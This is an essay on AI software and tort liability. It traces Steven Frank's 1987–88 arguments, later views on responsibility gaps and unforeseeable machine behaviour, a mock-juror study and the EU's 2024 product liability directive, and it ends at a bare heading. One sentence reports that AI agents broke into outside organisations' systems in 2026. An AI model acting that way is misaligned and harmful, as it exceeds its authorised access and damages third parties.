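# Steven J. Frank's 1987 analysis of tort liability for AI software and today's AI liability debates

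## What Frank argued in 1987 and 1988

Tort law covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can claim money. Its rules for machines developed around devices that people design, sell and operate, so after an accident a court could examine what the designer, seller or operator had done. AI software complicates this because it takes over tasks that require judgment, such as diagnosing a disease. If a program gives a wrong diagnosis and a patient is harmed, the fault might lie with the developer, the doctor who relied on the program, or nobody. American lawyers were already writing about this problem in the 1980s, and legislators and courts in the European Union and the United States have been working on it in the 2020s.

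Steven J. Frank's article "Tort Adjudication and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Software" appeared in the Suffolk University Law Review in 1987. He summarised it for AI researchers in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, published in AI Magazine in 1988. The arguments below come from that summary, and the longer article may qualify them. In spring 1988 AAAI, the magazine's publisher, listed Frank as an attorney with the Boston firm Nutter, McClennen & Fish. He is probably the intellectual property lawyer profiled in the legal directory Chambers (*Steven J Frank*, 2023), though this is a guess based on the name, city and dates. That lawyer graduated from Harvard Law School in 1986, so if they are the same person, Frank wrote the article about a year after graduating.

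Frank was writing for people who build software. He argued that the size of any one award matters less than whether courts will award damages at all in a given kind of case. That determines a developer's overall exposure, and therefore how much it makes sense to spend on debugging, safety analysis and quality control. In *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part One*, Frank (1988) predicted that courts and lawmakers would have to rethink principles older than the technology.

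### Expert systems and tort claims

Frank was writing about expert systems, a 1980s type of AI that applied rules or models drawn from human specialists to a narrow field. The computer scientist Bobrow defined them by their use of "explicit representations of knowledge" to perform at an expert's level. According to Roger Clarke, a programmer known as a knowledge engineer usually drew that knowledge out of a specialist and wrote it into the system.

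*Computer-Aided Medicine* (Mortimer, 1989), a law journal note on liability for medical systems, gives a toy example of the rules: if the patient has a runny nose, a temperature and sneezing, then the patient has a cold; if the patient has a cold, then prescribe aspirin. Real systems chained hundreds of such rules together and accepted a conclusion once its numerical score passed a threshold. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford, used 500 rules to diagnose bacterial blood infections. Most medical systems were still in development, but an offshoot of MYCIN was diagnosing lung disease at a San Francisco hospital.

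A patient harmed by such a program can sue the developer in tort without having a contract with it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a paper on AI agents, contrasts this with contract claims, which require a prior legal relationship. In Frank's account, the patient must show that the defendant fell short of a standard of care and that this caused the injury. The usual standard is negligence, which makes people liable for taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Courts apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to some unusually dangerous activities and to manufacturers and sellers whose defective goods injure consumers.

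Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. A claimant has to show a defect, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) lists the kinds that AI developers have to avoid: flaws in design or manufacture, and inadequate warnings or instructions.

### 1. Product or service

Frank argued that the liability standard for software depends on how closely the supplier works with the customer. Sellers of services were liable for negligence, while sellers of goods faced strict liability. He attributed this distinction to the ability of sellers of goods to spread a loss over many buyers through the price, not to danger. A developer with 10,000 customers can cover a $500,000 judgment by adding $50 to the price of each copy, but a developer who built one system for one hospital has no other buyers to share the loss.

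Software did not fit neatly as either a product or a service, and no court had yet decided in a tort case which it was. Frank agreed with most commentators of the time that the answer depended on the relationship between developer and customer. A team that spends months with a hospital's specialists, building a system around their practice, is supplying a service, so an injured person would have to prove negligence. If the finished program then suits a whole class of hospitals and the developer sells copies with little further help, those later sales look like product sales, and strict liability applies. The same code can therefore fall under negligence at first and strict liability later, and Frank accepted that some ambiguity was inevitable.

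Mortimer reached almost the same rule by comparing software to a suit, which may be tailored, ready-made, or ready-made and then altered. But Mortimer would have kept strict liability for errors in programming and production, and judged design mistakes by negligence. A patient harmed by a badly chosen diagnostic rule would then have to prove negligence even against a mass-market seller.

Other lawyers disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* reports that one commentator, Gerstner, leaned towards calling it a product, citing a case in which a court had treated electricity as one. Another, Cole, found the product label "partially applicable at best" and preferred to call software a service. Frank's test avoids this question, but it makes a patient's rights depend on a commercial arrangement in which the patient had no part.

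### 2. A wrong answer is not in itself a defect

Frank wrote that a claimant suing over a product must first show that it is defective, whichever standard applies. He doubted that a wrong diagnosis was enough to show this, since the law requires only that a human physician's diagnosis be reasonable.

The figures Mortimer reports for INTERNIST, a program covering about 500 diseases, illustrate the difficulty. Testers chose 19 New England Journal of Medicine cases containing 43 diagnostic problems. The program solved 25, the physicians who had treated the patients solved 28, and a group of clinical experts solved 35. Counting every miss as a defect would give the program 18 defects, but the treating physicians missed 15 problems and nobody would call them negligent for that alone.

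A court would therefore have to separate programming errors from the honest mistakes that any competent expert makes, a task Frank expected to be very difficult. A program that reads a Celsius temperature as Fahrenheit has a programming error, but one that ranks influenza above meningitis on ambiguous signs may have made the same call as a good doctor. Expert systems made the task somewhat easier because they could explain how they had reached a conclusion. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, raise the harder case of machine learning systems whose recommendations neither the physician nor the manufacturer can explain.

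Frank predicted from this that the standards for people and machines "will begin to merge as the tasks they perform grow similar". The prediction partly conflicts with his first argument. Strict liability is supposed to spare the claimant any inquiry into whether the defendant behaved reasonably. If a diagnostic program is defective only when its answer falls below what a reasonable expert would have said, much of that inquiry is still needed to prove a defect, and the mass-market buyer gains less from strict liability than the first argument suggests.

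### 3. The human expert between program and victim

Causation is narrower in law than in science. Too many events have some connection to any given injury, so judges make a policy choice about how remote a cause can be and still count. Frank described two kinds of test. One requires an unbroken chain of events from the defendant's conduct to the injury and excludes only extremely unpredictable results. It favours plaintiffs because it covers distant effects. The other test, foreseeability, makes defendants liable only for harm they could have foreseen, which favours defendants.

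Suppose a program controlling a factory drill places a hole in a bracket two millimetres off, weakening it. The bracket goes into a hospital bed, and three years later the bed collapses under a patient. Each event led to the next, so the patient has a strong case under the chain-of-events test. Under the foreseeability test, the developer can at least argue that nobody writing general-purpose drilling software would have thought of hospital patients.

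Frank thought that when a professional, such as a physician, used the program to advise someone, the professional's judgment would usually be a superseding cause, unless the computer communicated directly with the person harmed. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between an earlier act and the harm.

Frank also based an argument on medical licensing. The law treats something as a cause only if it contributes materially to the injury, and the rules against unauthorised practice prohibit a program from contributing materially to medical treatment. A physician who blames the program therefore admits to letting a computer act as a doctor. Frank argued that a profession that keeps outsiders from practising must in return accept "complete responsibility for professional misjudgment".

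The protection that human oversight gives developers varies with the work. In computer-aided manufacturing, where software runs the machines, any contribution the software makes without independent human oversight can link its developer to an injury from a badly made product. Frank expected these developers' exposure to grow as their programs took over more of the process. He thought developers of design software faced less risk, because human engineers would keep working alongside it for longer. Mortimer made a similar distinction within medicine. Staff relied on CAT scans without questioning their accuracy, and some intensive care units ran automatically, so a hospital might face strict liability when one of these systems injured a patient.

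The licensing argument shows that the physician is liable, but it does not rule out the developer's liability, as Frank wanted it to, because two careless parties can both be legal causes of one injury. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article on the Texas Law Review's website, argues that an intervening human act will probably reduce a developer's liability without removing it, through comparative fault, in which the court divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame.

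### The forecast about consumers

How much this third argument protects developers depends on how often an expert stands between the software and the consumer, which Frank expected to be the normal arrangement for the foreseeable future. He doubted that AI programs would be sold directly to consumers any time soon. In the short term, they were enormously expensive to produce. In the longer term, experts would be reluctant to give up control over their expertise, and the licensed professions had shown that they could defend themselves against unauthorised practice. This barrier kept developers out of the consumer market, but it also relieved them of much potential liability, because a consumer who relies only on a purchased program can trace an injury directly to it.

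Mortimer, writing a year later, expected home diagnostic systems in the near future. They would ask about symptoms and classify the ailment as an emergency, a problem for a doctor, or something likely to pass by itself. Such a program might recommend an antihistamine to someone short of breath without first asking about asthma. Mortimer thought the liability analysis was much simpler in this case because no professional would be there to catch the mistake.

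### 4. Strict liability does not cover purely financial loss

Courts generally allowed strict liability claims for physical injury and property damage but not for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Frank used this rule to analyze what happens when a physician tries to shift the cost to the developer. The example that follows applies his reasoning to an illustrative illness and illustrative sums.

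A physician sees a patient with chest pain, enters the details into a diagnostic program and accepts its diagnosis of pneumonia. But the patient has a blood clot in the lung. The delay causes lasting damage, and the physician pays the patient $500,000 in compensation. The physician then sues the developer for that amount.

The physician's strict liability claim fails, even if the program counts as a product and the physician can prove a defect. The patient suffered the bodily injury, and the physician's only loss is $500,000, which is pure economic loss.

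The physician's remaining claim is negligence, which requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care in debugging and packaging the program, including warning about its limitations. If the developer tested the program thoroughly and warned that it was unreliable for patients who had recently had surgery, as this one had, the claim probably fails and the physician bears the whole $500,000. If instead the developer knew that the program sometimes dropped an entry from the patient's record, and sold it anyway, the physician has a case. A court applying comparative fault might put 60 per cent of the blame on the developer for selling the program and 40 per cent on the physician for accepting its answer unchecked. The physician would then recover $300,000 and bear the other $200,000.

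Frank argued that how much debugging and how strong a warning the law requires depends on how the system works. A "deep" system reasons from a causal model of its field, such as how a clot affects blood flow and breathing, and should give acceptable results across the whole range the model covers. A "shallow" system links signs to conclusions without representing why they go together, as in Mortimer's rule about the running nose, and can go wrong without warning on a case its rules don't cover. Frank expected courts to demand more vigilance from developers of shallow systems and of deep systems whose models are not robust. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* relays a more specific suggestion from Cole that developers probably have a duty to build in cheap and simple checks for errors in the data that users enter.

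Together, the third and fourth arguments give the developer a strong defense against both the patient and the physician. The patient's injury is the kind that strict liability covers, but the physician's judgment comes between the program and the injury. Strict liability doesn't cover the kind of loss that the physician can trace to the program.

This defence has a gap that the 1988 summary does not discuss. American law also recognises claims for contribution, in which one wrongdoer asks another to share the cost of an injury for which both are liable. The harm in such a claim is the patient's injury, so the rule about economic loss need not defeat it. The physician would still have to show that the developer was liable to the patient, which would depend almost entirely on whether the physician's own decision had broken the causal chain.

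### 5. Courts will examine the machine, but a person will pay

Frank observed that when a device injures someone, courts examine the conduct of the manufacturer, the seller and the purchaser, and consider the device only for what it reveals about that conduct. He expected that once devices included electronic systems "capable of judgment and behavior", courts would directly examine how those systems performed. A court would ask whether a diagnostic program had diagnosed competently, much as it asks whether a doctor did.

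In Frank's view, liability would still fall on a human being or a corporation with a bank account, not on the program. In the second half of his article, on computers as expert witnesses, he likewise held that the programmer, the user or the party who put the computer forward would have to take responsibility for its testimony. A computer might one day answer questions under cross-examination, he argued, but it could not make the voluntary moral choice involved in promising to tell the truth.

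The inquiry Frank imagined would have been hard to carry out with the technology of the time. Computer output often counted as hearsay, evidence whose source is not in court to face questions, so judges could refuse to admit it. A program that followed fixed rules supplied by someone else also had no access to the reasons behind those rules. Frank thought that only systems able to build and maintain their own knowledge could properly defend their reasoning, and he called such systems a distant goal.

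### 6. Liability grows with trust

Frank's last argument is that "increased trustworthiness inevitably results in heightened liability", although a more reliable program should cause fewer injuries and his own remarks on deep and shallow systems imply that reliability makes reasonable care easier to prove. His third argument explains the increase in liability. People stop checking a program they trust, and each check they drop removes a human decision that could have broken the causal chain, so a larger share of the remaining accidents leads back to the software. Computers would also take on more tasks in which mistakes injure people, as they moved from "passive assistant to independent practitioner".

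Frank wrote that the growing responsibility would fall on the computers' "owners", an ambiguous word. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system owns it in the ordinary sense, and today's writers would call the hospital a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. But most of the article is about developers, and Frank named developers when he predicted rising exposure to liability in manufacturing. The sixth argument is therefore much clearer about the direction in which liability would move than about how developers and deployers would divide it.

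## Later arguments about unforeseeable behaviour and human responsibility

Frank left it unclear how developers and deployers would divide the growing liability he predicted. George Cole, a California lawyer working on the same questions, expected injured people to deal with that uncertainty by suing everyone.

### Who would be sued, and for what

Cole (1987), in *Expert System Liability*, a post to an online forum for AI researchers, predicted that "EVERYBODY INVOLVED" would be named in a lawsuit, because the claimant's lawyer would realise that it was legally unclear who was liable. The defendants would include the specialists whose knowledge went into the program and the knowledge engineers who encoded it, two groups that Frank's summary does not discuss separately. Cole thought the company probably could not fully shield members of licensed professions from liability. The engineers' liability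 would depend on the kind of mistake. Some mistakes could be attributed to either group. For example, either the specialist or the engineer might have been expected to notice that an investment program had no rules for the mood of the market.

Cole also said more than Frank about financial loss. Frank's physician had lost only money and so had to sue the developer in negligence. Cole pointed to a rule in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a business that carelessly supplies false information can owe compensation to people who lose money by relying on it. In 1973 a federal court let a school district sue a statistical bureau whose miscalculation had left a school underinsured when it burned down. In 1982 an Illinois court rejected a claim against IBM under the same rule, noting that IBM had sold the buyer equipment and software for processing the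 buyer's own information. The developer of a diagnostic program is hard to place between these cases because it sells software, as IBM did, to customers who are paying for answers, as the school district was.

Cole (1990), in *Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, preferred to treat AI as a service rather than a product, whereas Frank's answer depended on the supplier's involvement. Cole made an exception for programs in which a mistaken input could directly threaten life, such as one that administers medicine. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, he suggested applying the rules for ultra-hazardous activities to these programs. He therefore based strict liability on danger rather than, as Frank did, on the seller's ability to spread losses.

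Gerstner (1993), in *Liability Issues with Artificial Intelligence Software*, leaned towards classifying the software as a product and agreed with Frank that strict liability would cover injury but not economic loss. She had little doubt that the vendor owed its customer a duty of care, and she proposed that the standard of care for an expert system be that of an expert, or at least of a professional. The possible problems she listed included outdated knowledge and inadequate warnings, as well as users who entered bad data or relied too heavily on the output.

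Gerstner's standard would have partly fulfilled Frank's prediction that the standards for people and machines would merge, but American courts mostly refused to adopt anything like it. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) found that a federal appeals court had held computer consultants to a professional standard in 1989, but that nearly every court since had declined to follow it. Most of those courts pointed out that programmers had no uniform training, self-imposed industry standards or state licences.

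### Programs that change after sale

Like Frank, Cole and Gerstner were mainly concerned with programs whose contents people had supplied. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Karnow considered what would happen when programs worked in networks and modified themselves. He imagined Alef, a system that directs air traffic.

Aircraft manufacturers, pilots and control-tower staff have all written programs in Alef, and some of those programs have written others. Programs constantly join and leave the system and alter one another, so Alef may route the same flight differently on different days. People rely on this flexibility because no human could manage so much changing data.

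Karnow argued that Alef would eventually handle a new problem by a bad analogy with an old one. It might detect that proximity warnings sound long before a collision is imminent, and start routing aircraft too close to obstacles. He called such decisions pathological, meaning both unpredictable and destructive. To hold someone liable, a court must find that a reasonable person would have foreseen the type of harm that occurred, and knowing that software sometimes fails is not enough. Karnow concluded that courts should treat Alef's particular misjudgment as a superseding cause, like an unexpected storm, because no programmer, pilot or operator could have foreseen it.

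Developers could add fixed limits after each failure, but they would not know beforehand which limits were needed, and adding enough of them would destroy the flexibility that made Alef useful. Blaming the programs would not help either, because they cannot pay damages and the combination of programs that caused the accident may have existed only for a moment. Karnow therefore proposed a "Turing Registry", which would compensate injured people without requiring them to prove legal causation.

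In Frank's example of superseding cause, the physician's judgment breaks the causal link between the program and the patient. Karnow applied the doctrine to the program's own judgment, which in his example breaks the link between the victim and every human involved. Frank barely considers this possibility in his summary.

Karnow's argument is weakest on how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. Nobody could predict Alef's bad analogy, but a collision is an obvious risk of a faulty air traffic system. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* quotes Judge Richard Posner's comparison with a zoo that lets a tiger escape, in which the zoo cannot avoid liability by calling the tiger the superseding cause of the mauling. Likewise, if a developer must take care because its system is unpredictable, that unpredictability is a poor excuse when an accident results. Karnow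 himself called foreseeability a moving target, noting that bars were once not liable for drunk customers they watched drive away. After AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, developers would find it harder to call that type of harm unforeseeable.

Karnow's point about multiple authors has held up better. He described a hard-drive controller that worked well until new operating systems, including IBM's OS/2 Warp, caused it to corrupt data. A claimant may be able to show that the data loss was foreseeable and still not know whose component to blame. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, make a similar argument about current systems that adapt to their users, where human and machine contributions become too entangled to separate. They would replace the search for a cause with strict liability for enterprises or no-fault schemes for particular sectors.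 Strict liability alone would not be enough because, as Karnow noted, a claimant must still prove that the defendant's conduct in fact contributed to the injury.

### The responsibility gap

Karnow's problem was that the law might find nobody liable. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines it might also be unfair to hold anybody responsible. His argument has five steps:

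1. People are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal operation and the manufacturer for departures from the specification.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
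4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option, so society faces a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Requiring a specialist, like the human expert in Frank's analysis, to check each result would defeat the purpose, because the program is meant for places that have no specialist.

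Matthias contrasted these machines with expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned across the strengths of its connections, where nobody can read it directly. A system that learns by trial and error in use will also make errors as it learns. Frank had worried about separating programming errors from honest mistakes of judgment, but these errors may be neither, because the code can work as intended and still produce an answer that no competent expert would give.

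Many critics reject the move from the third step to the fourth. A developer who cannot predict each output still controls the system's design, testing and release, and a user decides where to rely on it. These critics think that is enough control for responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that responsibility must fall on the developer, the user or the machine, and that often none of them qualifies. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) presents a related reply to Sparrow, drawing on Sven Nyholm, that an AI system's actions are often joint actions with a group of people. Users share responsibility for these actions, and so do developers, because they design and supervise the system.

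Matthias conceded that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings, but considered this a separate question. A negligence case could rest entirely on that question, since carelessly selling a dangerous machine is itself a ground for liability. The argument about release is less convincing when everyone designed, tested and used the system with reasonable care and it still injured someone.

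Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) takes up that harder case. He gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he caused the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents, so he owes the parents an explanation. Kiener calls this obligation strict moral answerability. With a self-driving lorry, engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all owe an explanation, which leaves an abundance of responsible people. But a duty to explain is much weaker than blame, so someone who thinks of responsibility as blame can accept Kiener's whole argument and still find a responsibility gap.

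The disagreement has continued. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* names several philosophers who deny or challenge the gap, including Christian List, who suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility, as organisations do. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on either of two main solutions, one based on explanation and the other on keeping humans in control. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the field into "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope.

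Frank's view that a person or corporation would have to pay answers only part of this, because he left the moral question alone. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because strict liability already makes companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented. But payment does not establish that anyone deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the last of which means preventing harm. A damages award might encourage prevention, and a trial might force a company to explain itself, but neither makes a blameless engineer culpable.

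Frank also assumed there would be somebody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent could keep running after its owner dies, or that its owner could hide behind anonymous shell companies. One proposed answer is to make the machine a legal person. Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, suggested treating unattended machines such as automatic defibrillators as "incomplete" legal persons, with duties but no rights. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for robots. But a machine can pay damages only if someone has given it money or insurance, so personhood doesn't settle which human should pay. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) recommends keeping AI within existing legal categories.

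### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Courts still need a standard for deciding when a company should pay. Frank had doubted that a wrong diagnosis was enough to prove a defect. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Abbott proposed that a supplier should face negligence instead of strict liability if it could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person. The court would then examine what the machine did, not how the supplier designed it. Abbott wanted to encourage automation where it prevents accidents. He argued that courts should eventually judge people against computers, so a physician might be negligent for missing something that a program would have caught.

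Suppose a diagnostic program misses 10 serious illnesses in every 1,000 and physicians miss 20. Under Abbott's rule, the supplier could use those figures to qualify for the negligence standard. A patient whose illness the program missed would then have to show that a reasonable physician would have caught it. The rule makes explicit the merging of standards that Frank predicted and avoids the argument over what counts as a defect. It also leaves patients to bear the cost of the program's reasonable mistakes, even when the supplier has thousands of customers and could easily spread that cost among them through the price.

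The main difficulty is that machines and people make different mistakes. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* raises this problem for self-driving cars, citing the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who observes that AI might miss a freak event that any human would have noticed. If five of the program's ten misses were illnesses that any physician would have recognised, the program would count as negligent in those cases despite being safer overall. In the other five, its supplier would escape liability even if a cheap design change would have prevented them. Comparing the program with humans therefore does little to show whether the supplier could have built a safer machine.

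### The professional in the middle

Frank's claim that a physician's judgment would usually protect the developer has some support in American law. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Tobey says this and similar doctrines can break the causal chain between a manufacturer and a patient. Congress made a similar assumption in 2016, when it exempted some medical software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration if professionals could independently review the basis for its recommendations.

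Tobey expected this protection to weaken as software outperformed doctors. If a program detects patterns that no human can, it is unclear whether a doctor should be at fault for following a surprising recommendation or for rejecting it. As the doctor's review becomes less meaningful, courts will look beyond the doctor to people earlier in the chain, and the programmer may be the last human left in it. Frank had reached much the same conclusion, predicting that liability would grow with trust.

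The general law on superseding causes is less favourable to developers. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* argues that ordinary questions of foreseeability and shared fault have been replacing the doctrine. Courts will not treat a later act as a superseding cause if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer who knows that busy physicians accept its program's answers without checking them would therefore struggle to blame a physician for doing so.

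Courts still apply the doctrine, though. In a South Dakota case from 2002, a farmer broke a "road closed" sign with his tractor, and the township put it back in a worse position. After an accident a month later, the court held that the township's careless repair relieved the farmer of liability. A physician who examines the evidence, rejects the program's correct suggestion and makes a separate mistake looks more like the township than a physician who simply accepts a wrong answer.

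In states with joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault. A developer with only a small share of the fault may therefore have to pay the whole award and then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them.

Frank thought it fair for physicians to bear full responsibility, since their profession keeps everyone else out. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" expresses the opposite worry, that the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they could not control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes how a system might give a cancer diagnosis without the doctor knowing how the system reached it or how anyone could have prevented a mistake. A medical licence gives the doctor authority to overrule the system but no way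 to tell when they should. Frank's position was easier to defend for expert systems that could explain their conclusions. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes instead that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies share responsibility.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a mock-juror experiment on how people assign blame for harm involving generative AI. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided fault between the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In a third round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could revise them.

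Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Together they made 97 judgments that gave the AI a share of fault to be reassigned. In 71 of these (73 per cent), some of that share went to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer.

This first count overstates the shift, because removing the AI raises everyone else's percentage even if their relative blame stays the same. Three participants started with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another ended with 12 for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user, which scales up the original shares. The third ended with 25, 30 and 45, putting more blame on the victim and the user and less on the deployer. After the researchers allowed for scaling,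 blame still shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent.

The lower figure is the better measure of a crumple zone, and it suggests a real but limited tendency. The participants answered a survey individually and did not deliberate as jurors after a trial. The study also left the division of liability between developers and deployers to contract law, so it cannot show which of them jurors would blame.

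The shift can still cost victims money. Under comparative fault, a victim who bears 10 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss would recover $90,000, but only $75,000 if assigned 25 per cent, as the third participant did. Participants who learned about the financial consequences rarely changed their allocations enough to cross the thresholds at which liability or compensation changes sharply. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors put most of the blame on a user with no money, but the victim's own share of the fault would still be deducted.

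## The EU's product liability rules and its withdrawn AI directive

American law mostly leaves the division of liability to courts and juries, but the European Union has legislated on it. In 1985, two years before Frank's article, the EU made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. That law left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it. A directive requires member states to pass national laws that follow its terms, so injured people will sue under German or Italian law, for example.

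The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which a correction changed in May 2026. The 1985 law covers only products that reached the market before 9 December, so under the original wording neither law would have covered products that reached it on 9 December.

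### Software is a product however it is supplied

Article 4 of the directive lists software as a product. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts without binding them, add that this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, version prepared for signature).

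This removes the distinction that Frank's first argument depends on. A program built over several months for one hospital is a product, as is one that sells 10,000 copies. A hospital that develops a program for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Frank justified strict liability by the seller's ability to spread losses, which a developer with a single customer still lacks. European lawmakers argued more broadly that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share out the risks of modern technology.

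The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The rules therefore cover a program that miscalculates a dose but not a medical handbook that prints the wrong one. It is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that gives the same wrong dose. Its developer could argue that the patient relied on information, but the recitals list AI systems as software and state that software can cause damage when it runs, which favours the patient.

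### When a wrong answer is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large has a right to expect. Courts consider circumstances that include the product's instructions, foreseeable uses, cybersecurity and the effect of any ability to learn after sale. They do not consider how careful the developer was. This comes close to Frank's prediction that courts would directly examine how machines perform.

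A wrong diagnosis is still not automatically a defect, and the directive does not specify whether courts should compare a program with a competent physician or with other programs. The existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect. However, one provision may help patients because it requires courts to take into account a product's failure to prevent damage when preventing damage is its whole purpose, as with a smoke alarm. A patient's lawyer could plausibly argue that a cancer-screening program is such a product.

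Warnings protect developers less under the EU's product liability rules than in the negligence claims Frank described. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse by people who are not concentrating. Such misuse could include tired doctors accepting a program's answers unchecked.

The recitals also conflict with Karnow's view that courts should treat a machine's unpredictable decision as a superseding cause. Under them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

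### How a claimant proves the case

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also order the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

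Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link as well.

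Article 10 also helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. They then have to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. Suppose a program misses 30 of every 100 tumours on images from one make of scanner and 5 of every 100 on images from other makes, and no expert can explain the difference. A patient whose tumour it missed on an image from the first make could argue that these figures make a defect likely. If the court agreed, it would have to presume a defect. The developer could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that hospitals used that scanner for the most difficult cases.

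These rules should help patients harmed by systems whose recommendations nobody can explain. Under the recitals, a claimant need not describe the system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. But the patient still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, and a single wrong answer may not be enough.

### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence for defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer may therefore be liable for a faulty update, for failing to supply a necessary safety update, or for what a system learns after sale. The recitals make an exception when the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer has supplied.

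Article 11 also exempts a manufacturer from liability if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If the developer still controls the product after launch, it must also account for defects that become discoverable during that period.

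This defence partly conflicts with the recital on unexpected behaviour, and the outcome may depend on how a court describes the defect. In Karnow's air traffic example, nobody could have discovered the particular bad analogy in advance, but engineers could have known that the system lacked reliable limits on how close it might bring aircraft to obstacles. The defence probably fails if the court treats the missing limits as the defect, but it has a much better chance if the defect is the bad analogy, and the promise in the recital is then considerably weaker.

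Member states may keep existing national rules that deny manufacturers this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. A patient injured by an undiscoverable defect could therefore receive compensation in one country but not in another.

### The physician's mistake does not reduce the award

Frank thought the physician's judgment would usually break the causal link between the developer and the patient. Under Article 13, a developer's liability for damage caused by a defect is not reduced because a third party, such as the physician, also contributed. The defect must still have contributed, so a patient has no claim against the developer if the physician ignored the program. The patient's own fault can reduce the award.

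In Frank's example, the patient could claim the full $500,000 from the developer if the program was defective. The developer could then seek a share from the physician if national law allowed it. If the physician paid first, the physician would have no claim of their own under the directive because they had lost only money. But Article 5 allows claims by someone who has taken over the injured person's rights by law or contract. Where national law transfers the patient's claim to whoever pays the compensation, the physician or an insurer could use it against the developer.

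### Financial loss is still excluded

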